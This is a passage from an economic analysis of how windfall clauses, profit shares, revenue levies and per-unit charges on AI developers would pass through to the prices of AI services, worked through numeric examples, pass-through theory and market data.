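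A deal like that could raise or lower prices. A fee for every unit of electricity or every use of public data would make a data centre more expensive to run, while giving the government shares in the company would leave running costs unchanged. If the deal got data centres running sooner, there would be more computing capacity to sell, which should make AI cheaper. Byrne's fund is unusual among these proposals because the company gets something useful in return, so customers might be better off with the deal even if it included a fee.

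### Shares against cash

O'Keefe and colleagues saw payment in shares as a way to keep investors from moving to rivals that hadn't signed. They tentatively suggested letting the signatory pay the distributor in equity, using stock options or contingent convertible bonds (debt that turns into shares if a specified event occurs). The signatory could then sell new preferred shares whose claim on windfall profits ranked ahead of the distributor's. They thought this would greatly reduce the burden on new investors.

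A former equity analyst found this passage confusing and replied at length on the EA Forum, an online discussion site. The analyst's first objection was that companies can easily turn a cash payment into a share payment, or the reverse, so the choice between them hardly matters.

Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, has 100 shares worth $10 billion each, and owes $100 billion. If it pays in cash, it is worth $900 billion afterwards and each share is worth $9 billion. If it pays in new shares, it is still worth $1 trillion, but it has to give the distributor a tenth of the company, which takes about 11.1 new shares. Each of the 111.1 shares is then worth $9 billion. The old shareholders lose $100 billion either way. The company can also buy back the extra shares for $100 billion, which leaves it with the same value and number of shares as if it had paid in cash.

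The analyst also thought that ranking ahead of the distributor would do little for new investors. A senior claim is valuable mainly in a bankruptcy, because its holders get paid first. But a bankrupt signatory would have no windfall profit, so it would owe the distributor nothing. Investors in a signatory give something up if the company does extremely well, and being paid first in a bankruptcy doesn't compensate them for that.

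The report's idea would work better if new shares were exempt from the clause altogether. In the analyst's example, a company with 80 shares signs the clause and later issues 10 more. If the clause takes at most 50% of the profit belonging to the original shares, it can take at most 50% of 80/90, or 44.4%, of the company's total profit. Buyers of the 10 new shares lose nothing to the clause, so it gives them no reason to prefer a rival.

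But that would also make the clause easy to escape. A start-up that signed when it had three founders would issue exempt shares to investors and employees for years. Once the original shares were a small part of the total, it could sell more exempt shares and use the money to buy the original ones back. The clause would then apply to almost nothing, and the transactions would look like ordinary fundraising and buybacks.

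O'Keefe replied that later feedback had suggested it would be better to issue very junior shares on the day of signing and hold them in trust. These shares would be worth little at first because they would pay only after everyone else had done extremely well.

Suppose a signatory has 100 ordinary shares, with a 98% chance that the company will be worth $500 billion and a 2% chance that it will be worth $10 trillion. Its expected value is $690 billion, ignoring how long investors have to wait. It then puts junior shares in trust that carry a claim to 20% of any company value above $5 trillion. If the company reaches $10 trillion, the junior shares will be worth $1 trillion, and a 2% chance of that is worth $20 billion today. That leaves $670 billion for the ordinary shares, or $6.7 billion each instead of $6.9 billion.

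Someone who buys an ordinary share the next day pays $6.7 billion for something worth $6.7 billion. The people who owned the company when it signed have already borne the $20 billion cost, so new investors have nothing to complain about. The trick of issuing exempt shares no longer works either, as long as the junior shares carry a right to 20% of the excess however many ordinary shares there are. (The terms would also have to count dividends and buybacks. Otherwise the company could pay trillions to its ordinary shareholders and never be worth more than $5 trillion.)

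But investors who knew about an ordinary cash clause would also pay less for the company's shares. And junior shares don't remove the effect on new projects. Suppose the same company could spend $10 billion on a project that would add $600 billion to its value in the good future and nothing in the other one. A 2% chance of $600 billion is worth $12 billion, so without the junior shares the project would be worth doing. With them, the ordinary shareholders would get only 80% of the gain, worth $9.6 billion, and wouldn't want to pay for the project. So the analyst seems basically right that if the distributor is going to get part of the company's future profits, somebody else has to go without it, and new classes of shares can't do much to change that.

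Junior shares might be more useful for holding the company to its promise. O'Keefe and colleagues note that managers would owe legal duties to a distributor that held stock, and they list an ownership stake among the ways to stop a very powerful signatory from ignoring the clause.

In practice, shares and cash can be less interchangeable than in the example. A company that owed hundreds of billions of dollars might be unable to sell that much stock quickly at a fair price, so paying the distributor in shares would let it avoid cutting investment. The analyst also said that technology investors are surprisingly willing to ignore dilution. Many companies exclude share-based pay from the profit figures they emphasise, and investors often accept this because no cash has left the company. Anthropic's reported profit of $1.6 billion, for example, excludes it. If investors judge companies by figures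 like these, a payment in shares might worry them less than a cash payment of the same value, at least for a while.

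## Why a share of profit can leave prices unchanged

A payment set as a share of profit need not change a signatory's prices, whether it pays in cash or stock. A firm that wants as much money as possible already charges the price that earns it the most profit. If it must give away a fifth of its profit, that price still leaves it with the most money, because four-fifths of a larger profit is more than four-fifths of a smaller one.

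Suppose customers would use 120 units of an AI firm's service a day if it were free, and 10 fewer for every dollar the firm charges per unit. A unit might be a million tokens, and each one costs the firm $2 to supply. At $7 it sells 50 units and makes $5 on each, for a profit of $250. The last two columns below show what the firm would keep under a flat 20% payment and under a toy windfall function, in which it pays nothing on the first $100 of profit, 20% of the next $100 and 50% of the rest.

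| Price | Units sold | Profit | Kept after a flat 20% | Kept under rising brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 70 | $210 | $168 | $185 |
| $6 | 60 | $240 | $192 | $200 |
| $7 | 50 | $250 | $200 | $205 |
| $8 | 40 | $240 | $192 | $200 |
| $9 | 30 | $210 | $168 | $185 |

The firm's best price is $7 whether it makes no payment, the flat payment or the bracketed payment. At that price, the flat payment is $50. If the firm raised its price to $8 to recover that money, its profit would fall to $240 and it would keep $192 instead of $200, so its owners and customers would both be worse off.

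The general argument takes one line of calculus. Write π(p) for the firm's profit at price p, and W(π) for the windfall function. The firm keeps π − W(π), and a small change in the price changes that amount at the rate

(1 − W′(π)) × π′(p),

where W′ is the marginal obligation and π′ is the effect of the price on profit. As long as the marginal obligation is below 100%, the first factor is positive, so what the firm keeps rises and falls with its profit and peaks at the same price. Upton, in *Lectures in Microeconomics*, writes the flat version as (1 − λ)(R − C), with revenue R, cost C and tax rate λ. The firm can't do anything about λ, so it makes R − C as large as it can, just as before.

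The illustrative windfall function passes this test, even with US corporate tax on top, but Bostrom's ceiling fails it. If the firm in the example could keep nothing above $240, it would keep the same $240 at every price from $6 to $8, so it might charge any of them. A sudden jump in the total owed could also change the price. If the firm owed 20% of all its profit once profit passed $245, it would keep only $200 at a price of $7, but could keep $245 by charging either $6.29 or $7.71.

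Competition alone doesn't change this result. Whatever prices its rivals charge, a profit-maximising firm's best price is the same with or without the payment, so the market settles at the same prices. However, the argument assumes that the payment doesn't affect the firm's costs. *Profit Tax Evasion under Wage Bargaining Structure* (Wu, 2016) shows that taxes on profit can affect production when a firm bargains with a union over wages. This probably matters little for tokens, whose marginal cost is mostly computing time and electricity.

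The idea was already standard when Goode (1946) reviewed the American corporate income tax for the US Treasury in *The Postwar Corporation Tax Structure*. Goode reported that most economists thought a tax on profit had no direct effect on prices, because competition sets prices in some markets and monopolists already charge the most profitable price in others. In two surveys of businessmen, published in 1928 and 1943, a large majority of those with an opinion said they couldn't pass the tax on, usually because of competition, while a minority regarded it as a cost that prices had to cover. Goode had no statistical evidence to settle the matter.

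### From land rent to mining taxes

Part of the theory comes from land taxes. A tax on the value of unimproved land doesn't reduce the amount of land, so the owner can't escape it by supplying less. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) trace this idea to Henry George's writing in 1879 and extend it to profits from market power in AI. In theory, a government could take almost all of this economic rent without affecting production, but in practice someone has to distinguish the rent from the reward for an earlier risky investment.

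In 1948 the economist E. Cary Brown analysed a tax on a firm's cash flow that avoids this problem. The firm deducts the full cost of an investment at once, instead of spreading the deduction over many years. Howitt and Sinn (1989), in *Gradual Reforms of Capital Income Taxation*, compare the tax authority to a dormant partner that pays the same share of an asset's purchase price as it receives of the asset's returns.

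Suppose a project costs $100 million now and returns $150 million in a year, and the tax rate is 20%. The government in effect puts in $20 million and gets back $30 million. The firm puts in $80 million and gets back $120 million. Its return is 50%, the same as without the tax, so any project worth doing before is still worth doing.

Governments rarely want to pay companies that are losing money, so Garnaut and Clunies Ross (1975), in *Uncertainty, risk aversion and the taxing of natural resource projects*, proposed a resource rent tax for mining. The firm pays the whole $100 million itself but carries the loss forward with interest. At 10% interest, it can deduct $110 million from its later revenue of $150 million, so it pays 20% of the remaining $40 million, or $8 million. If investors also discount future money at 10%, this tax is worth the same to them as Brown's version.

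That works when the mine is certain to succeed. If it fails, the government loses $20 million of its own money under Brown's tax, while under the resource rent tax the firm is left with a deduction it cannot use. Investors would want a higher interest rate on their losses to make up for this, and the right rate differs between projects. Garnaut and Clunies Ross (1979), in *The Neutrality of the Resource Rent Tax*, accepted that a strictly neutral tax would need separate settings for every mine, which would require a great deal of information.

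Smith (1999), in *The Impossibility of a Neutral Resource Rent Tax*, calculates how widely the neutral rate could vary for a firm that must build its mining capacity before it knows the size of the deposit. With an ordinary interest rate of 5%, the neutral rate is 15.5% when output sells for 11 times what the capacity to produce it cost, counting interest until the output is sold, and 57.5% when it sells for three times that amount. Once the firm can also choose how much to explore or when to invest, no rate is neutral. Lund (2015), in *Optimal resource rent taxation when nations are credit constrained*, similarly argues that only a government that commits to treating losses like profits, with payouts if necessary, can avoid distorting investment.

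The windfall clause in its illustrative form is cruder than either tax. The distributor takes a share of the profit in windfall years but contributes nothing in the earlier loss-making years, and the firm can't carry those losses forward. In Brown's terms, the distributor becomes a partner after the risky part is over. The neutrality result is therefore most reliable for decisions whose costs and benefits fall in the same year, such as what to charge a customer who buys only once. But many AI customers buy repeatedly, and firms take this into account when they set prices.

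### Low prices now, profit later

A firm may charge less than the price that would maximize this year's profit because customers who try its model will build products around it or get used to it. The price cut is an investment, and a clause with rising rates makes it less attractive.

Suppose a signatory in the 1% bracket expects to be in the 20% bracket when the new customers start to pay off. Giving up a dollar of profit today costs it 99 cents, since it would have owed the other cent. A dollar of profit later is worth only 80 cents to it. To break even, it needs $1.24 of later profit for every dollar it gives up today, leaving interest aside. That is about 24% more than it would need if the marginal obligation stayed the same. (US corporate tax makes the increase 24% to 28%, depending on whether the firm has reached the limit on deductions.)

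In the earlier example, suppose each unit sold today also brings in $4 of profit later, in today's money. Without a clause, the firm would charge $5 instead of $7. It would make $210 today, and the 70 units would bring in another $280 later. If the firm's marginal obligation is 1% today and will be 20% later, the best price is $5.38, and the firm sells about 66 units. Customers pay almost 8% more at launch than they would without the clause, years before the firm makes any large payment.

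Howitt and Sinn found the same effect in their model of Brown's tax. When the rate rises over time, the government takes a larger share of the returns than it contributed to the cost. Bradford likewise warned that people save and invest less if they expect a consumption tax to rise and get no compensation.

The 24% figure assumes that the firm is sure to reach the 20% bracket, but no AI developer can be sure of that. If a developer owes nothing today and expects a tenth of its later profit to come from a future in which it is in that bracket, the required payoff rises by only 2%. The big model developers seem closer to this second case today, so signing a clause now would probably have little effect on their launch prices. The effect would grow as a windfall became more likely.

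The opposite could also happen if a signatory in the 20% bracket expected new rivals to push it back into the 1% bracket. It would lose only 80 cents today for each dollar of profit it gave up, and would keep 99 cents of each dollar it got back later. In the example, its best price would be about $4.53. Customers of a large firm in decline might therefore get unusually low prices.

Rising brackets also make risky pricing decisions less attractive. *The right tax at the right time* explains that a progressive rate ends the equal sharing of gains and losses under Brown's tax, because the government takes a larger share of big gains than it bears of losses or small gains. Suppose a firm can keep its current pricing and earn $1.2 trillion for certain, or try a new pricing plan with an even chance of earning $800 billion or $1.62 trillion. The new plan raises expected profit by $10 billion, but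 at today's thresholds it lowers what the firm can expect to keep by about $22 billion, because only the good outcome reaches the 20% bracket. The risky plan could involve higher or lower prices, so this effect could push prices either way.

Applying a clause's brackets to profit added up over the firm's whole life, with interest, would remove much of the timing problem, because a dollar given up today and a dollar earned later would face the same rate. Letting firms carry forward only their losses would help less. The firm in the example still makes a profit in the first period, $210 instead of $250, so it has no loss to carry forward.

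AI companies seem to compete for customers in this way, although it is hard to say how much. In July, *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war* (Chang, 2026) reported that OpenAI was considering cutting the price of its flagship software by 75% to counter gains by Anthropic's Claude and cheap Chinese models. *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that by October OpenAI was gaining ground on Anthropic, and both had to persuade investors that their businesses were sustainable.

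*OpenAI 的大模型价格战，历史早已写过结局*, by a commentator writing as 研外之意, compares OpenAI's price cuts with those of Amazon's cloud business, which cut prices more than 100 times between 2006 and 2018 while making a profit. Amazon was passing on lower costs, but OpenAI had an operating loss of $9.3 billion on revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so the commentator suspects that investors are paying for some of its cuts.

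OpenAI may well sell tokens for less than they cost to supply, but its operating loss doesn't show this, because the loss includes research and training. Costs have also fallen. 信報財經新聞's *OpenAI減價丨下調兩款AI模型價格 最多減80%* reports that OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% and that of the mid-range Terra by 20%, and attributed part of the reduction to efficiency gains. The price of Sol, the flagship, stayed the same.

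To detect the timing effect, a researcher would need to compare a signatory's introductory offers with those of similar firms that hadn't signed, adjusting for differences in costs. The gap should appear before the signatory reaches the 20% bracket and be largest for products that customers find hard to leave. It should close once the firm is well inside the bracket, because the firm then pays the same rate now and later. Internal documents would help even more, because they could show that the clause was affecting prices if the sales team subtracted future windfall payments when calculating how long a new customer takes to pay off.

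### When profit is not the only aim

Managers often want things that don't show up as profit, such as many users, public goodwill or political influence. A profit-based payment makes these cheaper. If a signatory in the 50% bracket gives up a dollar of profit to please its customers, its owners lose 50 cents and the distributor receives 50 cents less.

Suppose the managers in the example would give up $1 of their owners' money for each extra unit sold because they want as many people as possible to use their model, and that this time the extra sales bring no later profit. They charge $6.50 without a clause, about $6.38 with a 20% payment, and $6 with a 50% payment. At $6 they sell 60 units instead of 55, and profit falls from $247.50 to $240. Under the 50% payment, the owners and the distributor each lose $3.75, so half the cost of the lower price comes out of money that would have gone to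 the people the distributor helps.

The price falls by only 12 cents in the 20% case. The larger effect requires a 50% marginal obligation, which no firm is likely to face. Corporate tax already has the same effect on a smaller scale, since it takes 21 cents of each dollar that a profitable American company could have earned.

Some AI developers are nevertheless likely to have such aims, and managers with the power to pursue them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its legal purpose includes a public benefit as well as profit. In a list of takeaways from its stock market filing, Mowshowitz writes that a special class of shares will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely, so outside investors who wanted higher prices might have little say. O'Keefe and colleagues expect signatories to care about their standing with the public and governments, and cheap AI is an obvious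 way to improve it.

But an unusual aim could also push prices up. Managers who thought society was adopting AI too quickly could charge more to slow adoption, and the clause would again reduce the loss to their owners. Managers who cared about the distributor's work as much as about their own shareholders would still count a dollar of lost profit as a full dollar, because half of it would have gone to people they wanted to help. In the example, they would go back to charging $6.50. A company that signed out of concern for the beneficiaries may be closer to this case than one that signed for publicity.

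If managers were cutting prices for reasons other than profit, the signatory's margin over marginal cost should shrink when it enters a higher bracket, while its rivals' margins stay about the same. A price cut meant to win future business would look similar at first, but the two should differ later, because a firm that cut prices for goodwill wouldn't need the new customers to become more profitable. Such a firm might also make its largest cuts where the public would notice them, such as in a free version or a discount for schools. Unchanged prices wouldn't show that managers cared only about profit, because they could instead spend more on research or a nicer office, which would also cost the firm less in a higher bracket.

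### Profit left untaken

A firm can't recover a windfall payment by raising its price unless it currently charges less than the most profitable price. A firm may charge less to grow quickly, to avoid attention from regulators, or because it sets prices with a simple rule.

Suppose the firm in the example wants as many users as it can get, but its shareholders insist on keeping at least $160 of profit. It charges $4, sells 80 units and makes exactly $160. If it has to give away 20% of its profit, it needs to make $200 to leave shareholders with $160. It can do that by raising the price to $4.76 and selling about 72 units. The distributor receives $40, and the shareholders lose nothing. Customers lose about $58, partly by paying more and partly by going without units they would have bought at $4.

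Managers who want more users can therefore respond to the same payment in opposite ways. If they are free to trade profit for users, the payment reduces the after-payment profit they give up to gain each user, so they lower the price. If they have to deliver a fixed amount to shareholders, they must earn more before the payment, so they raise the price.

*The Potential For Short‐Run Shifting Of A Corporate Profits Tax* analyses firms that try to sell as much as possible while still making a minimum profit. It concludes that a tax on profit gives these firms a reason to raise prices, especially if their costs are high, and finds support for this among American brewers. AI developers may behave this way while they are growing, although a company with a windfall is less likely to be struggling to make its minimum profit.

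Other firms set prices by adding a target margin to their costs. Goode's minority of businessmen, who thought that prices had to cover the tax, may have worked this way. For such a firm, the average payment matters more than the marginal rate. The signatory in the illustrative example makes $5 trillion and owes $488 billion. To keep the full $5 trillion after the payment, it would need to make $5.61 trillion, because it would also owe 20% of the increase. If its profit margin were 20%, its revenue would be $25 trillion. A price increase of about 2.4%, small for any one customer, would then bring in the extra $610 billion a year, assuming that no customers left.

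Most firms that could easily raise their prices would probably have done so already, since investors tend to notice when a company forgoes that much money. This argument is weaker for a company that has held back because it fears a political reaction. A firm with $3 trillion of annual profit might worry that higher prices would lead to price controls or a break-up. Once it was giving hundreds of billions of dollars to good causes, it might feel safer charging more, and could cite the payments as its reason. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the firm might instead keep its prices down for fear of being seen to fund charity with customers' money.

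Customers may cover part of a windfall payment if the firm had been charging less than its most profitable price, and this case would be the easiest to detect in the accounts. If a firm is already charging its most profitable price, raising the price must lower its profit before the payment, other things equal. So if a signatory raised its prices when its payments began, and its profit before the payment rose by more than changes in demand and costs could explain, its earlier prices had been below the most profitable level and its customers were covering part of the payment.

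## How a charge on sales or usage reaches AI prices

A charge on revenue or usage can raise prices even when a firm already charges its most profitable price, because the charge changes which price is most profitable. In the earlier example, customers use 120 units a day minus 10 for every dollar of the price per unit, each unit costs the firm $2 to supply, and its most profitable price is $7. If the firm must pay $1 for every unit it sells, each unit costs it $3 and its most profitable price rises to $7.50. If it must instead pay 20% of its revenue, its most profitable price rises to $7.25.

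| Payment | Best price | Units sold | Amount handed over | Firm keeps | Customers lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7.00 | 50 | $0 | $250.00 | $0 |
| 20% of profit | $7.00 | 50 | $50.00 | $200.00 | $0 |
| 20% of revenue | $7.25 | 47.5 | $68.88 | $180.50 | $12.19 |
| $1 per unit | $7.50 | 45 | $45.00 | $202.50 | $23.75 |

(The last column counts both the higher price and the units that customers no longer buy.)

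The revenue levy raises the price because the firm keeps only 80 cents of each dollar that customers pay but still bears the full cost of serving them. It now needs $2.50 from a customer to cover a $2 cost. Write τ for the levy rate, p for the price and c for marginal cost. The firm makes (1 − τ)p − c on each unit, which is the same as

(1 − τ) × (p − c/(1 − τ)).

The first factor works like a tax on profit and doesn't change the profit-maximizing price. The second is the margin of a firm whose marginal cost has risen from c to c/(1 − τ). In the example, marginal cost rises by 50 cents and the price rises by half that, or 25 cents.

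If c is zero, c/(1 − τ) is also zero, so a levy on revenue is the same as a levy on profit. A firm that could supply its service at no cost would charge $6 in this market with or without that levy, but a charge per unit would still raise its price.

The revenue levy also raises the price less than a per-unit charge that brings in the same amount. To bring in $68.88, the per-unit charge would have to be about $1.65, which would push the price to $7.82.

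### Half, all or more than all

Half of the $1 charge reaches the price because the example has a single seller and a straight demand curve. Nobody buys at $12, and the firm's best price is always halfway between $12 and its marginal cost. The charge raises marginal cost by $1, so the best price rises by 50 cents.

More competition means that more of the charge reaches customers. Suppose n identical firms sell the same service, and each decides how much to supply on the assumption that its rivals' supply won't change. The price settles at (12 + nc)/(n + 1). With two firms, the $1 charge moves it from $5.33 to $6, and with four firms, from $4 to $4.80. The pass-through rate is n/(n + 1), which gets close to one as the number of firms grows. Under perfect competition the price equals marginal cost, so it goes from $2 to $3 and customers pay the whole charge. (They are still much better off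 than the monopolist's customers, who pay $7.50.)

These results assume that every seller pays the charge. If only one of several firms pays it, the market price rises by less.

The shape of the demand curve can matter even more than the number of sellers. Each monopolist in the next table starts with a price of $7, a marginal cost of $2, and an elasticity of demand of 1.4, which means it would lose 1.4% of its sales if it raised its price by 1%.

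| What happens to demand as the price rises | Pass-through rate | Price with a $1 unit charge | Price with a 20% revenue levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each extra dollar loses the same number of units (linear) | 0.5 | $7.50 | $7.25 |
| Each extra dollar loses the same percentage of sales (exponential) | 1 | $8.00 | $7.50 |
| Each extra 1% loses the same percentage of sales (constant elasticity) | 3.5 | $10.50 | $8.75 |

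When demand is linear, the remaining customers become more sensitive to price as it rises, which soon makes further increases unprofitable. When elasticity is constant at ε, their sensitivity stays the same, and the firm always charges ε/(ε − 1) times its marginal cost. Here that multiple is 3.5, so an extra dollar of marginal cost adds $3.50 to the price. Knowing the firm's price, its costs and how many customers it would lose by charging slightly more isn't enough to tell which row of the table it is in.

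A general formula covering all these cases comes from Weyl and Fabinger (2012), in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*, which appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* the following year. For a market of similar firms that all pay the charge, the pass-through rate is

ρ = 1 / [1 + θ/ε<sub>θ</sub> + (ε<sub>D</sub> − θ)/ε<sub>S</sub> + θ/ε<sub>ms</sub>].

- θ measures market power. It is a firm's margin over marginal cost, as a share of its price, multiplied by the elasticity of demand for the whole market. It equals 1 for a monopoly, 0 under perfect competition, and 1/n for the n firms above.
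- ε<sub>D</sub> is the elasticity of demand for the whole market.
- ε<sub>S</sub> is the elasticity of supply. It is infinite if every extra unit costs the same and close to zero if firms have no spare capacity.
- ε<sub>ms</sub> describes the shape of demand. The value of 1/ε<sub>ms</sub> is 1 for linear demand, 0 for exponential demand, and −1/ε for demand with a constant elasticity of ε.
- ε<sub>θ</sub> describes how market power changes with the amount sold. If competition gets weaker as prices rise and sales fall, this term is negative and pass-through is higher. If market power stays the same, the term disappears.

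With constant marginal cost, linear demand and θ = 1/n, the formula reduces to 1/(1 + 1/n), or n/(n + 1).

A charge can still do substantial harm when the pass-through rate is low. For a very small charge, a monopolist loses as much as it hands over, and customers lose a further ρ times that amount. In the first table, the $1 charge brings in $45 but costs the firm $47.50 and its customers another $23.75. As with the tax on cans, the result is the same whether the firm or its customers send the money. If customers paid the dollar themselves, the firm would cut its price to $6.50 and they would still pay $7.50 in total.

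### What another million tokens costs

Running a large AI model is expensive, whereas software is usually described as having almost no marginal cost. OpenAI had revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and spent $3.5 billion on serving customers, mostly on inference (running the models), according to *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026). It therefore spent 61 cents per dollar of revenue, more than twice the share in the example, leaving a gross margin of 39%.

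Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that Anthropic's computing costs rose to 58% of revenue in the third quarter. The research company Sacra points out that this figure overstates the cost of serving customers because it includes computing for other purposes.

If OpenAI's 61 cents per dollar of revenue is also its marginal cost, a 3% government levy on revenue would act like a cost increase of about 1.9% of the price. Customers would pay 0.9% more if OpenAI passed on half of that increase, and 1.9% more if it passed on all of it. The levy would not raise the price if the service cost nothing to supply, and would raise it by 3.1% in a perfectly competitive market.

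But the average cost can be a poor guide to the cost of the next million tokens. Anthropic has $630 billion of contracts for computing capacity, 70% of it non-cancellable, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). It has to pay for that share whether or not it uses it. When reserved machines would otherwise sit idle, serving another customer costs Anthropic very little, so a levy on revenue should have almost no effect on the price it wants to charge.

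At busy times, serving one more token may cost more than the average. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing capacity in the third quarter, about half of its computing bill, at higher prices than under its other contracts. The purchase turned a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter into a $567 million loss (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If Anthropic would have rented less of this capacity with fewer customers, its marginal cost was well above its average cost. So the same 3% levy could have affected the company's most profitable prices very differently a few months apart.

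### How AI customers respond to prices

The best estimate of how customers respond to AI prices comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where app developers buy tokens from many companies. Several companies often offer the same open-weight model, which anyone can download, at different prices. The researchers could therefore measure how a company's sales changed when its price changed relative to the others' on the same day. They found an elasticity of 1.11, so a company that charged 10% more sold about 10% fewer tokens.

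*State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found a much weaker relationship, in which models priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. But it compared different models, and people pay more for better ones. Demirer and colleagues also got a lower figure, 0.55, before they accounted for differences between models.

Neither figure is quite the right one for the pass-through formula. The elasticity of 1.11 describes how customers choose between sellers of the same model. Many customers who leave one seller stay in the market, so demand for AI as a whole must be less sensitive to price, at least in the short run. OpenRouter's software also chooses the seller for some customers, partly on price, so the estimate doesn't reflect only customers' choices.

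The estimate is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's accounts. A profit-maximizing firm facing an elasticity of 1.11 would charge about ten times its marginal cost. OpenAI's revenue is only 1.6 times what it spends on serving customers, which would maximize profit at an elasticity of about 2.6. Customers may respond more to prices over a year than from day to day, OpenAI may keep its prices low to attract users, or its marginal cost may be far below its average cost.

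Still, the numbers give a rough idea of θ. If OpenAI's 39% margin is typical and demand for the whole market has an elasticity below 1.11, θ is below about 0.43. With linear demand and constant marginal cost, at least 70% of a charge on the whole industry would then reach customers. (If marginal cost were close to zero, θ could be much higher and this bound would fall to about half.)

Market shares give a similar answer. A standard index of concentration runs from near 0 for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that the index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years in the market for running language models. Five firms of nearly equal size would produce the lower figure, which implies a pass-through rate, n/(n + 1), of about 0.83. Within single uses such as programming, health and marketing, Demirer and colleagues found values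 between 3,000 and 5,000 on OpenRouter, equivalent to two or three equal firms and a pass-through rate of roughly 0.67 to 0.77.

Market shares don't show how readily customers would switch, though. Weyl and Fabinger's θ can also be calculated from what a firm's lost customers do next. If 60% of the customers who left OpenAI after a price rise went to other AI companies, and the rest stopped using AI, θ would be 0.4 for a market of similar firms.

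Nobody has published that percentage for the big developers, but usage data suggest that each has a fairly loyal group of customers. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it took customers almost one for one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and usage of OpenAI's and Google's leading models hardly changed. Among business customers of Microsoft's cloud, slightly more than half used only one model in a given month. Most of the others gave nearly all their work to a single model, so they were probably just trying out alternatives.

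However, customers evidently do switch models when they have a good enough reason. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60% of usage, and none of them had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point that year. But a better model is a stronger reason to switch than a 2% price difference.

The shape of demand is harder to determine. Weyl and Fabinger suggest that pass-through is low for products that save everyone about the same amount of money, and high for products whose value varies a lot between customers. AI seems closer to the second kind. OpenRouter customers working on search engine optimisation paid an average of $1.40 per million prompt tokens, while those doing translation paid 17 cents. The gap partly reflects their choice of model, but it's some reason to expect more pass-through than linear demand implies.

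A pass-through rate between 0.7 and 1 seems the best guess for an industry-wide charge when computing capacity isn't scarce. A 3% levy on revenue would then raise prices by 1.3% to 1.9% at OpenAI's average cost. The guess could easily be too high or too low, especially because the OpenRouter data come mostly from start-ups and programmers.

### Slower price cuts and tighter limits

Customers might never see a price go up, because AI prices are falling quickly. The price of a model about as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of roughly 1,000 in two years, according to Demirer and colleagues. Du finds that prices halve every 1.1 years for the cheapest group of models and every 1.55 years for the middle group.

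If a levy made prices 2% higher than they would otherwise have been, the cheapest models would reach any given price about 12 days later, and the middle group about 16 days later. A price that would have fallen from $1 to 20 cents would fall to 20.4 cents instead, a cut of 79.6% rather than 80%. Customers would bear the cost even though they saw no price increase.

A fixed charge per token would become larger relative to the price as AI gets cheaper. A charge of 10 cents per million tokens is small for a model that sells for $1 per million. But if the price halves every 1.1 years, the charge will equal the price in less than four years. A levy on revenue would avoid this because it shrinks along with the price.

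But Du finds no clear downward trend in the prices of the most advanced models, partly because models that reason at length before answering cost far more than others. The developers of closed models, which customers can only use through the developer or its partners, also tend to leave each model at its launch price. On OpenRouter, a closed model's price had a 1.8% chance of changing in any week, compared with 5.5% for an open model's. Anthropic also launched Claude 4 Sonnet at almost the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A developer that rarely changes its prices might respond to a charge by keeping the price and making its next model slightly cheaper to run, and so slightly less capable, than it had planned.

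Monthly plans change even less often. ChatGPT Plus has cost $20 a month since February 2023, according to an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, and other plans also have round prices, such as $8 and $200. A charge of a few cents per customer may seem too small to ever affect such prices, and companies have used this argument in court. In an American price-fixing case over laptop batteries, the defendants said an overcharge of about $2 per laptop couldn't have reached buyers, because shops set laptop prices in much larger steps.

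Arduini (2026), in *Focal Pricing Constraints and Pass-Through of Input Cost Changes*, proves that this argument is wrong on average. Most prices don't move after a small cost increase, but a few jump by a whole step. Suppose companies price their plans in steps of $10, and would pass on half of any cost increase if they could choose any price. If a charge adds $1 to the cost of serving each subscriber, about 19 plans in 20 keep their old price and one goes up by $10. The average increase is 50 cents, the same as without the steps.

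The proof assumes that price steps are equal, that the pass-through rate is constant, and that nobody knows how close a given firm is to its next price rise. The last assumption matters most. A company that has just designed a plan to be profitable at $20 is probably not close to raising its price to $30, so a small charge might not affect the price for years. Real plans also aren't evenly spaced in price, so the result is approximate at best.

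A company can also keep the price and reduce what the plan includes. If a $20 plan allows 1,000 requests a month, cutting the limit to 976 raises the price per request by about 2.5%, the same as charging $20.50. Few subscribers would notice, and a researcher who looked only at the $20 price would miss the increase. Arduini points out more generally that firms able to adjust quality or pack size can avoid the constraint of round prices, so the pass-through rate should be about the same once those changes are counted.

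The choice between taxing usage and taxing revenue matters most for free versions. Suppose a free user costs a company $1 a month to serve and brings in an average of $1.20 a month from later upgrades, after the cost of serving the upgraded plan. A usage charge that adds 25 cents to the monthly cost makes the free version unprofitable, so the company has a reason to lower its limits or offer a weaker model. A levy on revenue adds no charge for free use and only makes upgrades slightly less valuable to the company, so a 3% levy would probably leave the free version worth offering.

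### When computing capacity is scarce

The price can also stay the same because the firm is already selling all it can supply. Suppose the firm in the example has only enough computers to supply 40 units a day. It charges $8, the price at which customers want exactly 40. If it had no capacity limit, its best price with a $1 charge per unit would be $7.50, but customers would then want 45 units, more than it can supply. So it keeps its price at $8 and pays the $40 a day itself.

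The price stays at $8 until the charge reaches $2. At that price, another unit of capacity would add only $4 of revenue, because the firm would have to cut its price to sell the unit. Supplying it would cost $2, so the extra capacity is worth $2 to the firm, a value economists call a scarcity rent. A smaller charge comes out of this rent, while a larger one leads the firm to sell fewer than 40 units at a higher price. If many competing firms shared the 40 units, the rent would be the whole $6 gap between price and marginal cost, and the price would stay at $8 for any charge up to $6.

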